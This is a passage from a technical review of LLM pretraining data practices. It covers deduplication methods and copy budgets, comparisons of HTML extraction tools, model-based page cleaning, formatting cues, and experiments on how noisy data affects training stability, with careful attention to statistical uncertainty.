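Removing duplicate documents, which made up 84% of the tokens, slightly lowered the average benchmark score. Removing repeated passages raised it by up to one point, whether or not MinHash deduplication was applied first. Keeping only one copy of every passage was the weakest of the subdocument methods, and it lowered the Natural Questions score below that of the original corpus. Perhaps some repeated lines state facts that a model needs to see several times.

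The copy budget sets the number of copies to keep from two quantities, the number of times C that a piece of text occurs in the corpus and its length L in characters:

g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

α(L) = max(0, 1 − L/512)

T = 1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L), rounded up

The first line is the average number of copies that survive sharded deletion, as calculated earlier. Wang and colleagues kept this curve but made N a setting unrelated to real shards, so it can be 100/3. The second line allows fewer copies of long pieces, because long repeats are more often templates, and keeps only one copy of any piece of 512 characters or more.

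If a 128-character line occurs 100 times and N = 100/3, then 1 − 1/N is 0.97 and g is 100 × 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9. The length factor is 1 − 128/512, or 0.75, so the budget is 1 + 3.9 × 0.75 = 3.93, which rounds up to 4 copies. If the same line occurs 10,000 times, g is practically zero and the budget is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which rounds up to 1 copy.

| Copies in the corpus | Kept, 128 characters | Kept, 400 characters |
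|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 33 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept rises and then falls as a line becomes more frequent, so the rule keeps more copies of a line found 33 times than of one found 100 times. It treats high frequency as a sign of boilerplate, which agrees with what the researchers saw when they read samples.

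In the final step, the program deletes a run of surplus pieces only if the run is at least 100 characters long, so that documents don't lose scattered fragments. The recipe site's menu and copyright line has 71 characters, so it stays on all 4,000 pages unless the text next to it is also surplus. The method therefore removes long boilerplate but leaves much of the short boilerplate in place.

The gain was larger on web pages that contain code. Wang and colleagues applied the copy budget to a corpus of 561.5 billion tokens, removing 10.6% of it, and compared the result with the original corpus.

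| Test | No deduplication | Copy budget |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 36.93 | 39.30 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.53 | 57.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.99 | 14.72 |
| FullStackBench | 35.29 | 37.37 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 53.18 | 58.53 |
| Average | 37.98 | 41.40 |

All five scores rose. The largest gain, on HumanEval+, is uncertain because the test has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gain on ARC-Challenge, which has over a thousand questions, is more reliable. The researchers did not run the other deduplication methods on this corpus, so the result shows that removing repeated passages helped, but not whether the copy budget worked better than a simpler rule would have.

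### Are the gaps larger than chance?

Wang and colleagues report one run for each version, so the variation between identical runs is unknown. The error from testing on a limited number of questions can be calculated. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which gives a score near 33% a standard error of 1.3 points. The usual sizes of all eight tests imply a standard error of about 0.25 points for the average. For the difference between two averages, it would be about 0.35 points if the scores were independent, but it is somewhat lower because every model answered the same questions.

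By this measure, the 1.0-point gap between the copy budget and the original corpus is probably real, while the 0.38-point drop after MinHash could be chance. The 0.11-point gap between the copy budget and exact-substring removal is far too small to distinguish from chance. Variation between training runs would add uncertainty to all three comparisons.

The ranking of the runs is better evidence. All four runs with subdocument deduplication scored above both runs without it, which would happen by chance one time in 15 if the methods made no difference. Wang and colleagues also note that the gaps persisted over the later checkpoints, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because successive checkpoints of one run share the same random start and data order.

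The models scored 51% to 54% on CMMLU, a Chinese test of academic knowledge with four options per question. A model trained only on 295 billion tokens of English web pages would be unlikely to do so well, so the runs may have started from a model with earlier training. If so, the scores measure what each corpus added to existing knowledge, and the effect on a model trained from scratch could be larger or smaller.

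### How many copies a short run meets

The 294.9 billion training tokens are 4.7% of the original 6.28 trillion. The corpus could contain one copy of a page from each of its roughly 100 snapshots, and a page with that many copies would appear fewer than five times in the training run. The average page had 6.2 copies in the corpus, so it appeared 0.3 times in the run.

If every page had exactly 6.2 copies, about one token in eight would repeat a page already used in training. The true share is higher because copies are spread unevenly, but few pages would reach the repeat counts that were most harmful in the controlled experiments. The run without MinHash was therefore a weak test of whether duplicate pages harm a model. A developer who trains on the entire corpus would repeat the most common pages about a hundred times each.

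In the FineWeb study, Penedo and colleagues did a similar calculation for an imaginary corpus of 20 trillion tokens made of 100 identical snapshots, so that every document had 100 copies. Almost every document would be unique in a random sample of 1 billion tokens, but most would occur several times in a sample of 1 trillion. They ran their deduplication tests on 350 billion tokens, and in a sample of that size each document from the imaginary corpus would appear 1.75 times on average.

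Repeated lines are different because some occur so often that even a small sample contains many copies. The Tencent run trained on 29% of the corpus that remained after MinHash, so a footer with 10,000 copies would have appeared about 2,900 times, but a line with 20 copies only about six times. The run on the code pages used about half of its corpus, so a passage with 20 copies would have appeared about ten times. This may be one reason why the gain was three times as large on the code pages, though the two experiments also used different text and different tests.

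In experiments by Fang and colleagues, duplicates lowered scores when a small training run contained as much repetition as a full one, but a model trained on a random sample with few copies outscored one trained on the deduplicated corpus. The Tencent runs resemble the second case, with a much smaller gap.

### Deduplication also selects pages

A corpus with duplicates can do better in a short training run because pages with many copies tend to be better pages. Deduplication gives a page that appears in 50 snapshots the same weight as a page that appears in only one.

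Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 snapshots of FineWeb together, starting with the newest and working back, comparing each one with those already processed. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. Models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens did little better than models trained without any deduplication, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

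To find out why, they took one of the oldest snapshots, from 2013, and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication and another on the removed text, which came to 171 billion tokens after it was deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot held a near-copy, which would favour pages that their owners soon took down and pages that nobody copied.

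They deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, and the resulting models matched those trained on RefinedWeb. Their explanation is that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that also removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They did not test the effects of removing large and small clusters separately. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different samples and random seeds and compared the averages, which makes their comparisons more reliable than most.

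Four methods of removing repeated text from the remaining 20 trillion tokens all produced worse models than leaving the corpus alone.

| Method | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| One copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| One copy of each run of three lines, ignoring numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |
| One copy of each line of 10 words or more, then dropping documents with fewer than 3 sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |

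This seems to contradict the Tencent result, in which keeping one copy of each piece did slightly better than the original corpus. The order of the steps probably explains the difference. Penedo and colleagues removed lines while the same page could still be present in dozens of snapshots, and they chose the surviving copy of each line at random. If a page of 30 lines appears unchanged in 20 snapshots, each line survives in only one of the 20 copies, so each copy keeps one or two lines on average. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate pages first, always kept the earliest copies in a fixed order, and left short runs alone. Their pages lost footers and quotations but kept most of their own text.

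Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended the work to other languages in *FineWeb2*. They deduplicated each language's data across all snapshots, then trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the data from before and after deduplication, in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Deduplication generally improved scores, but the gains varied widely, and some languages gained little or nothing. The variation had no visible connection with how much text a language has online.

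After deduplication, FineWeb2 repeated some of the surviving pages, a step it calls rehydration. It chose them by how many copies each page originally had and how often its quality filters rejected pages with that number of copies. In French, the filters rejected pages with no copies and pages with the most copies at above-average rates, and rejected pages in between least often. Most other languages showed the same U shape, shifted according to the size of the corpus. Pages whose number of copies had the lowest rejection rate appeared ten times in the training data. Those with an above-average rejection rate appeared once, and the rest fell in between. Rehydration generally raised scores, even in languages where deduplication had little effect.

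The best recipe in *FineWeb2* removes duplicates and then puts many of them back. The experiments used a small model, and a weight of 10 might repeat pages often enough to harm a very large one, so developers would have to test the weights again at a larger scale. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese with 41 billion tokens, takes a more cautious approach. It keeps one page from each cluster and stores a weight that grows with the size of the cluster. The weight is capped for very large clusters, which the paper treats as signs of spam or boilerplate. Developers can use the weights or ignore them.

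### Choosing between methods

Two other projects compared ways of deduplicating a corpus, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the gain. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each.

| Method | Average of 9 tests |
|---|---|
| Exact matching and MinHash | 48.20 |
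| Exact matching, substring matching and MinHash | 49.15 |
| Bloom filter, first version | 47.83 |
| Bloom filter, second version | 49.22 |

A Bloom filter is a compact table that records which runs of words a program has already seen. Gowtham and colleagues used one to find repeated runs of 13 tokens, first within paragraphs and then within documents. Unlike the first version, the second still records the unrepeated parts of documents it drops.

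The best and worst of the four methods differ by 1.4 points. Because the researchers cut the larger tests to 1,000 questions, each average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and four equally good methods would be expected to differ by about 1.1 points from best to worst. The ranking may therefore be mostly chance. The comparison also had no run without deduplication, and a run of 20 billion tokens would contain few copies of anything except boilerplate.

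In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan (2026) first used MinHash to cut their corpus from 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. They then compared the documents' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to find pages that shared meaning but little wording. This removed another 19%, leaving 6.42 billion. Many of the removed pages came from templates, such as salary calculators with one page for each American state, and the largest clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages.

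Similar meaning is a less reliable sign of duplication than shared wording. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check pairs of documents and found that 37.5% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more were not real duplicates. They therefore required more than one match before removing a document. A match in that top band counted 8 points, one between 0.90 and 0.92 counted 2, and they removed a document only when its total exceeded 10. This cut the error rate to 28% in the top band and from 85% to 44% in the lowest, so the method still discards a good deal of text that is not duplicated.

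They report that models of 3 billion parameters did worse without the semantic step, but show this only as a curve. It is also unclear what they compared, because the text describes leaving out the semantic step while the curves are labeled as semantic versus exact deduplication. If the control run also lacked MinHash, the gain is the combined effect of both steps.

### Which duplicates to remove

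The case for removing duplicates is strongest for long boilerplate and templated text with hundreds or thousands of copies. Such text appears often enough in short training runs to measure an effect, and removing it raised scores in both Tencent comparisons. The case is also strong for very large clusters of near-identical pages, although the evidence there is less direct.

For pages that recur in a few dozen snapshots, the most defensible setting for now is to keep a few copies, chosen by quality. Keeping only one copy of each removes some of the extra weight that better pages get, and keeping all of them risks the losses that Fang and colleagues measured. Lines that occur two to four times are probably not worth removing, since they rarely repeat within a run and many are ordinary writing.

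The main gap in the evidence is an experiment that separates repetition from selection. It could start from the 6.28 trillion tokens and draw 5% of the clusters, with every copy in each. That gives about 314 billion tokens, roughly the length of one Tencent run, in which each page appears as often as it would in full training. Three versions of the data would then have the same number of tokens:

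- the sampled clusters with all their copies
- different pages with no repeats, chosen so that pages from large clusters are as common as in the first version
- pages with no repeats, one from each cluster, with all clusters equally likely, as in ordinary deduplication

The first and second versions have the same mix of pages, so comparing them would measure the harm from repetition. The second and third differ only in their mix, so comparing them would measure the effect of selection. Training on each version with and without its most frequent lines would show whether boilerplate has a separate effect.

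Each of the six versions would need several runs. If results from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is a guess, three runs per version would be enough to detect a gap of half a point. The copy budget and exact-substring removal differ by only 0.11 points, so distinguishing them would take about 60 runs of each.

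## Do leftover boilerplate and broken formatting inside pages matter?

Deduplication leaves mangled tables, stray HTML and most short menus in the corpus, so removing them requires better text extraction or editing the pages afterwards. In small models, either approach raises average benchmark scores by about one point. Some of that gain comes from training on different text or using fewer tokens per page, so the harm from the noise itself is hard to isolate. The choice of extraction tool has a much larger effect on skills that depend on formatting, such as reading tables.

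### Similar scores from different pages

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li and colleagues extracted text from the same raw pages with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They filtered and deduplicated each version as in DCLM-baseline, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens from each. They scored the models with CORE_V2, an average over DCLM's language-understanding tests.

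In single runs, trafilatura scored 29.6 and resiliparse 28.5. Over three runs each, trafilatura averaged 28.6 and resiliparse 28.3, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7, so most of the original lead was due to chance. jusText scored 29.3 in its only run. At 7 billion parameters, resiliparse led with 42.6, followed by trafilatura with 41.9 and jusText with 41.2, again from one run each.

Earlier results like these led developers to treat the tools as interchangeable and to choose by speed or by how many tokens survive the filters. Yet only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one tool. In 7.6% of the web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single tool supplied at least 80% of those pages. This is probably because the filters act on the extracted text. A recipe extracted with 30 lines of navigation menu may fail a quality classifier that would accept the recipe alone.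 Equal scores therefore don't show that the tools extract equally clean text, because the pages each tool handles worst tend not to reach the model.

Li and colleagues combined the surviving pages of all three tools, keeping one version of each page. For their longest 7-billion-parameter runs, resiliparse alone gave 386 billion tokens. The combination gave up to 662 billion, or 71% more, after they relaxed the quality filter slightly for the other two tools. The score rose only from 47.4 to 47.6. Relaxing the filter for resiliparse alone gave 650 billion tokens and a score of 47.1. Its MMLU score was 47.4, compared with 50.8 for the combination.

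The extra text helps most when text is scarce. Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 145 billion tokens drawn from a quarter of the raw pages. The resiliparse version was so small that the model saw it 15 times, and that model scored 30.8. The model trained on the combined version made 8.7 passes and scored 33.5. With all of the raw pages, the two models made 3.6 and 2.1 passes and scored 33.9 and 33.8, respectively.

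Combining the tools can also bring duplicates back. If two pages are nearly identical, deduplication may keep the first in the resiliparse version and the second in the trafilatura version, so the combination contains both. A second round of deduplication removed 7% to 8% of the tokens, which still left up to 58% more tokens than resiliparse alone. This second round had an inconsistent effect on the scores.

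| Model size | Version kept when several tools saved a page | Before second deduplication | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Random | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| 1 billion | Fixed order of preference | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| 7 billion | Random | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| 7 billion | Fixed order of preference | 43.1 | 41.8 |

Two single runs of the smaller model would typically differ by about 1.2 points by chance, based on the variation between identical runs. Nobody measured that variation for the larger model. Its rise of 2.8 points looks substantial, but the other comparison at that size shows a fall of 1.3, so the table is not evidence that the second round helps or harms.

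### Tables and code

The tools differ much more on pages with tables. Li and colleagues used each tool to extract text from pages with genuine data tables, then mixed that text with ordinary web text so that it made up a fifth of the training data. They tested 7-billion-parameter models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Tool used on the table pages | Score |
|---|---|
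| resiliparse | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
| No table pages, twice as much training | 1.1 |

jusText's version added little but the surrounding prose, because that tool usually drops tables. Trafilatura, which can lose the contents of cells, writes tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates columns with vertical bars. Resiliparse puts spaces between cells. The resiliparse model did best even when the test presented the tables in Markdown, so keeping the cells probably mattered more than the style of the layout. Li and colleagues note that they can't rule out other differences, such as how the tools treat the text around a table.

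All of these scores are low, but a model with more training can gain a lot from the same pages. When Li and colleagues added the resiliparse table pages to the last phase of training for an existing 7-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 5.0 to 22.7, compared with 29.3 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A change like this would barely show up in a general benchmark average.

Pages with code gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues made them a quarter of the training mix, alongside a quarter of ordinary source code, and tested the models on HumanEval programming problems in five languages. When they continued training a model already trained on some code, it scored 25.0 with pages extracted by resiliparse, 24.0 with trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText, against 22.5 without the pages. Models trained from scratch scored 18.1, 18.6 and 16.1, in the same order, against 18.9 without the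 pages. In both cases, using jusText's version was worse than leaving the pages out. jusText often drops the code itself.

### A language model as the extraction tool

In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built MinerU-HTML, which replaces the fixed rules of such tools with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. A program first splits a page's HTML into blocks and strips out most of the code that controls appearance. The model then labels each block "main" or "other", and the program keeps the main blocks and converts them to Markdown. The model can output only those two labels, so it can't add text that wasn't on the page.

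Running a model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much, but most sites build their pages from templates. Ma and colleagues grouped pages with the same structure, ran the model on one page from each group, and turned its output into rules for the rest. They estimate that 300 billion pages form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to process only 0.4% of the pages.

On 7,887 pages where people had marked the main content, MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 and trafilatura 0.64, where 1 is perfect overlap. Their scores were closer on a collection of older benchmarks assembled by other researchers, at 0.80 and 0.78. A subset of 545 pages was used to test how faithfully each tool reproduced code, formulas and tables.

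| Tool | Code blocks | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Fidelity scores like these are a poor guide to what a model learns. Resiliparse scored almost zero on tables because the measure compares rows and columns, which resiliparse does not mark. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, models learned far more about tables from resiliparse's output than from trafilatura's.

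To test the effect on training, Ma and colleagues extracted two Common Crawl snapshots with both MinerU-HTML and trafilatura, then applied the same filters and deduplication to each version. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 62 billion tokens, averaged 50.82% across 13 benchmarks with the MinerU-HTML text and 49.74% with the trafilatura text. Because only the extraction tool differed, they call the 1.08-point gap direct evidence that extraction quality matters.

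The gap is about as large as the standard deviation that Li and colleagues found between identical small runs, although on a different set of tests. If it is real, it may have more to do with missing text than with leftover noise. The MinerU-HTML pages were 16% longer on average, and the filtered corpus was 17% larger, so the models probably saw many different pages. Ma and colleagues also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare 10,000 pairs of extracted pages. After weighting for how common each difference in length was, it chose MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time. It tended to choose the longer version, picking MinerU-HTML's in 75% to 98% of the pairs where that one was longer and trafilatura's in 51% to 92% of the pairs where that one was longer. This suggests that rule-based tools do harm mainly by dropping useful text.

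### Editing a page after extraction

Developers can also clean text that another tool has already extracted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a page with numbered lines and write a short list of edits, which an ordinary program carries out. The model can delete a range of lines, replace a string within a line, insert a line, keep the whole page unchanged or delete it.

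Here is how they could apply to an invented page from the recipe site. The title has run into the first ingredient, which often happens when extraction loses a line break.

| Line | Extracted text | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home · Recipes · Log in | `remove_lines(1, 1)` |
| 2 | Lentil soup2 onions, 300 g lentils | `replace_str(2, "Lentil soup2", "2")` and `add_line(1, 1, "Lentil soup")` |
| 3 | `Fry the onions&nbsp;for ten minutes.` | `replace_str(3, "&nbsp;", " ")` |
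| 4 | Add the lentils and simmer until soft. Share on Facebook | `replace_str(4, " Share on Facebook", "")` |
| 5 | You may also like: Pea soup | `remove_lines(5, 6)` |
| 6 | © 2021 Hillside Kitchen. All rights reserved. | Covered by the edit above |

The four remaining lines are the title, the ingredients and the two steps. A page that needed no changes would get `keep_all()`, and a login page or a page of keyword spam would get `remove_all()`. The edits refer to the original line numbers, so deleting line 1 doesn't renumber the others. Writing edits takes much less computing than rewriting the page, especially a long one.

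To create training examples, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, clean about 2 million documents. A program compared each cleaned document with the original and converted the differences into edits. They based the approach on two earlier systems, ProX and RefineX. They report that ProX can delete and replace text but can't insert any, and that it may edit the wrong place when a string occurs twice on a page. RefineX also compares original and cleaned versions, but keeps only the deletions. Its developers had not released it, so Zhao and colleagues compared UltraX only with ProX.

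They took about 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora and trained models of roughly 1 billion parameters on the original text and on the two edited versions. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Corpus | Unedited | ProX | UltraX | Tokens removed by ProX | Tokens removed by UltraX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| RedPajama-V2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 | 21.8% | 19.9% |
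| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| Ultra-FineWeb (FineWeb pages chosen by a classifier) | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| FineWeb pages chosen by ProX's document filter | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 | 8.0% | 3.4% |

UltraX gained between 0.7 and 1.1 points over the unedited text, and ProX gained 0.2 on average. The limited number of test questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, so no single row is conclusive. But UltraX came first on all five corpora, which would happen about once in 240 tries if the three versions were equally good.

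The AICC row differs from the results of Ma and colleagues, whose models did better when trained on AICC than on FineWeb. Here the unedited AICC sample scored 3.5 points lower than FineWeb, and UltraX deleted a third of the sample. The two results may not contradict each other, because the released AICC corpus covers many languages and comes from later snapshots than the one Ma and colleagues tested. Still, they show that a more accurate extraction tool doesn't guarantee a cleaner corpus.

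### How much of the gain comes from removing noise?

The UltraX experiment is better suited to this question than the extraction experiments, because every version of a corpus started from the same pages. On FineWeb, UltraX left 36% of the documents unchanged, edited 62% and emptied 3%. The edits were small, averaging 2.3 operations per edited document. Most deletions covered three lines or fewer, and many were near the end of the page, where footers and share buttons tend to be.

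Even so, part of the gain comes from saving tokens. All the models trained on about 21 billion tokens, so a model with edited text got further into a second pass over it. The unedited FineWeb model's score rose from 44.3 to 45.1 between 16 and 20 billion tokens, a quarter more training. At that rate, removing 8.5% of the text, which makes room for 9% more of the rest, should account for about 0.3 of the 1.06 points. On AICC, where UltraX deleted a third of the tokens, the same calculation gives about 0.7 of the 0.8 points. These estimates are rough because the slope between two checkpoints is noisy.

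Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which edits mattered by allowing only some of them on FineWeb.

| Edits allowed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.08 |
| Keeping or deleting whole documents | 45.22 |
| The above, plus deleting and inserting lines | 45.35 |
| Whole-document decisions, plus replacing strings | 44.91 |
| All five operations | 46.14 |

The full set of operations gained 1.06 points, while no partial set gained more than 0.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the operations work best together. This is plausible, since they made the partial sets by removing operations from complete programs, which can damage a page. For example, without the insertion in line 2 of the recipe, the replacement would delete the title. But each row comes from a single run, and run-to-run variation could produce much of the pattern.

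UltraX can insert text, which ProX and RefineX cannot, but this is unlikely to explain its lead over ProX because it inserted text in only about 0.6% of FineWeb documents. ProX seems to delete more useful text than UltraX. In one example, ProX deleted the specifications from a page about a pocket watch and kept a note about engraving, though Zhao and colleagues chose such examples to show ProX's weaknesses. They also had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade 80,000 edited documents, and UltraX averaged 9.60 out of 10 while ProX averaged 9.17. DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced the cleaned text that UltraX learned from, so it was partly grading its own judgement.

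Henriksson and colleagues tested line deletion alone. They trained a classifier on the lines GPT-4o mini had labelled and used it to score every line in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Then they trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on the original text, on a version without the lowest-scoring 8% and on one without the lowest-scoring 25%, with five runs of each. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage. Models trained on either filtered version reached the best score of those trained on the original text in about a third fewer training steps.

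The final gain is harder to interpret. Henriksson and colleagues report it as 0.1 points and the filtered models' final accuracy as 0.31. If both numbers were on a scale from 0 to 1, the unfiltered model would have scored 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the gain is probably much smaller than 0.1 on that scale. The experiment did not test deleting 8% or 25% of the lines at random, which they list as future work, so it is unclear how much the choice of lines mattered. HellaSwag also rewards fluent everyday prose, and the deleted lines included references, tags and contact details, which help little with that test.

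Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, separated the effects more clearly. They split documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to decide whether to drop each chunk, leave it unchanged, or send it through one or more cleaning steps. One step deletes noisy lines, another uses a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite the chunk with better formatting and grammar, and a third uses the same model to add explanations.

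They also ran the steps as fixed pipelines on 40 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2, then trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of each pipeline's output. The first step changes which text the model sees, because other chunks take the place of those it drops. The last column gives the computing used to process the corpus.

| Processing | Average of 11 tests | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOPs) |
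|---|---|---|
| None | 37.63 | 0 |
| Drop worthless chunks | 38.88 | 52 |
| Drop chunks and delete noisy lines | 39.09 | 97 |
| Also repair the formatting | 38.22 | 572 |
| Also add explanations | 39.59 | 1,236 |
| DataOrchestra (steps chosen for each chunk) | 39.99 | 782 |

Dropping chunks raised the average by 1.25 points, and deleting noisy lines from the remaining chunks added only 0.21, which is too small to distinguish from chance. RedPajama-V2 is more lightly filtered than FineWeb, so there was more to drop. On FineWeb, UltraX's whole-document decisions gained just 0.14 points. The best results in the table come from adding explanations, but that puts new content into the corpus, so those gains don't measure how much harm the noise did.

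The full system's gain over unprocessed text was larger in larger models, at 2.9 points for 7 billion parameters and 2.4 for 0.5 billion. By the formula C = 6NT, training the smallest model took about 60 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so processing its data with DataOrchestra took 13 times as much computing as training it. The computing needed for processing doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for a large one.

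The evidence suggests that once the worst pages are removed, leftover lines of boilerplate do a model little harm beyond taking up tokens. They may have a small further effect, for which the UltraX results are the best evidence.

### Damaged letters and equations

Decoding errors, faulty text recognition and broken equations damage text that a developer wants to keep. None of these experiments varied one such kind of damage while holding everything else fixed. The fidelity scores from Ma and colleagues show that trafilatura and resiliparse often damage formulas. But their training comparison changed every part of the page at once, so it doesn't show how much the damaged formulas affect the trained model.

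Three results come closer, and none of them shows clear harm. The first concerns Python, where a program stops working if it loses its indentation. Li and colleagues observed that trafilatura removes indentation from code on web pages, while resiliparse preserves it better. Yet the models trained on trafilatura's version scored higher on HumanEval's Python problems, 28.0 to 26.7 with continued training and 23.2 to 20.5 from scratch. HumanEval has so few problems that differences of this size could be due to chance. The models also saw plenty of intact source code, which may have taught them the correct indentation.

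The second is the formatting repair step in the pipelines of Huang and colleagues, which lowered the average by 0.9 points. The harm probably came from the rewriting. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on rewritten text exposes a model to less varied language, and the score recovered to 39.25 when they mixed in good original text. The third is the UltraX run limited to whole-document decisions and string replacements, such as fixing stray HTML, which scored slightly below the unedited text.

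A direct test would start from correctly extracted pages, damage a known share of the equations or accented letters as real extraction tools do, and train otherwise identical models on each version. The models would have to be evaluated on tasks that depend on the damaged material, such as mathematics problems or French text, because a general average would probably miss the effect, as it did with tables. Results for random tokens can't replace this test, because extraction errors are systematic.

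### Is formatting noise at all?

Developers also disagree about whether to keep headings, bullets and other marks of structure. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traces how whether datasets kept them varied by accident. To remove menus, C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which also removed most headings. On the recipe page, this rule alone would delete the title and the ingredients and keep the copyright line, which ends in a full stop.

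Freeburg quotes Meta's Llama 3 report as stating that Markdown, compared with plain text, harms a model trained mainly on web data, so Meta removed all the Markdown markers. It took care to preserve the structure of pages with mathematics and code. Li and colleagues see a possible parallel in their own results, where a model learned less from trafilatura's Markdown tables than from resiliparse's plain ones. Ma and colleagues got their gain with Markdown output, but the text between the markers had also changed, so their result does not show that the markers helped.

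Freeburg argues that marks such as headings are a training variable that nobody records. If a heading reliably marks each break between parts of a text, Freeburg reasons, a model has less need to learn to infer breaks from the prose, for instance from a change of scene. In *Moby-Dick*, every full stretch of 8,192 tokens contains at least one chapter heading. Removing these headings deletes about 0.5% of the book's tokens and leaves a continuous text of 283,267 tokens.

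Freeburg measured the share of 8,192-token stretches with no headings, list markers or similar marks in thirteen corpora. The share was 89% in C4, 60% in FineWeb and 15% in a collection of PDF documents that a vision model had converted to text. The PDF figure is uncertain because Freeburg's repeat measurements gave 27% and 30%. The figures for web corpora cover only their few documents of at least 8,192 tokens, and the repeat measurement for FineWeb used just 62 stretches.

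Freeburg also tested five trained models of 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. Deleting a heading made the following prose harder for them to predict, but writing the heading in a different notation made no difference. If that is right, removing Markdown symbols, as Meta did, keeps the cue because the heading still stands on its own line, while C4's rule removes the cue.

Freeburg, an independent researcher working alone, acknowledges the work's weaknesses. Freeburg predicted that PDF converters would invent headings in ordinary prose, but their output had slightly fewer headings than the originals. Seven of the first ten corpus measurements can't be reproduced because the original run left no detailed record. More importantly, the evidence shows that models use headings, but not that training on headings makes them worse at following long texts. Freeburg grants that every published benchmark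 comparison favours keeping structure, and that nobody knows how much unmarked text a model would need.

The extraction pipeline that Ma and colleagues built could help settle whether formatting matters. It stores each page as a list of labelled elements, such as titles, paragraphs, tables and formulas, before it writes any Markdown. The same pages could therefore yield three corpora, one with marked headings, one with headings as plain lines and one with no headings. Models trained on these corpora would differ only in the formatting they had seen, so testing them on tables, short questions and book-length passages would show which skills depend on it.

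## Does noisy data make training unstable?

Noise could also harm a model by making its training fail. The loss normally falls smoothly, but in large runs it sometimes jumps. A jump that recovers, often within a few steps, is called a loss spike, and one that does not recover is called a loss divergence. After a divergence, developers have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and train again from there, which can waste a lot of computing. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. While training its 7-billion-parameter model, the team once went back 22,124 steps and lost about 440 billion tokens of training, or 2% of the run.

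Developers often blame bad data when training becomes unstable. A controlled experiment showed that random text can make a run diverge, but a small change to the architecture prevented the divergences in the one model size where the researchers tried it. Records of large runs suggest that bad data mostly triggers spikes in models that were already close to instability.

### Random tokens in clean text

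*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, reports a controlled experiment. They took part of the text that Meta used to train Llama 4, treated it as clean, and introduced random tokens in one of two ways. The first was to insert random tokens between the real ones. For example, a 450-token document received 550 random tokens to reach 55% noise. The second was to overwrite real tokens at random until noise made up the chosen share.

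Each run lasted 20,000 steps of about 260,000 tokens, or 5.2 billion tokens in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, stayed near its peak, as it would early in a run of 15 trillion tokens. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Chance has a large effect on the outcome. Of four runs with the same 1.3-billion-parameter architecture and 15% noise, two diverged. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each setting with 20 random seeds and reported the share that diverged. No run on clean text diverged at any model size.

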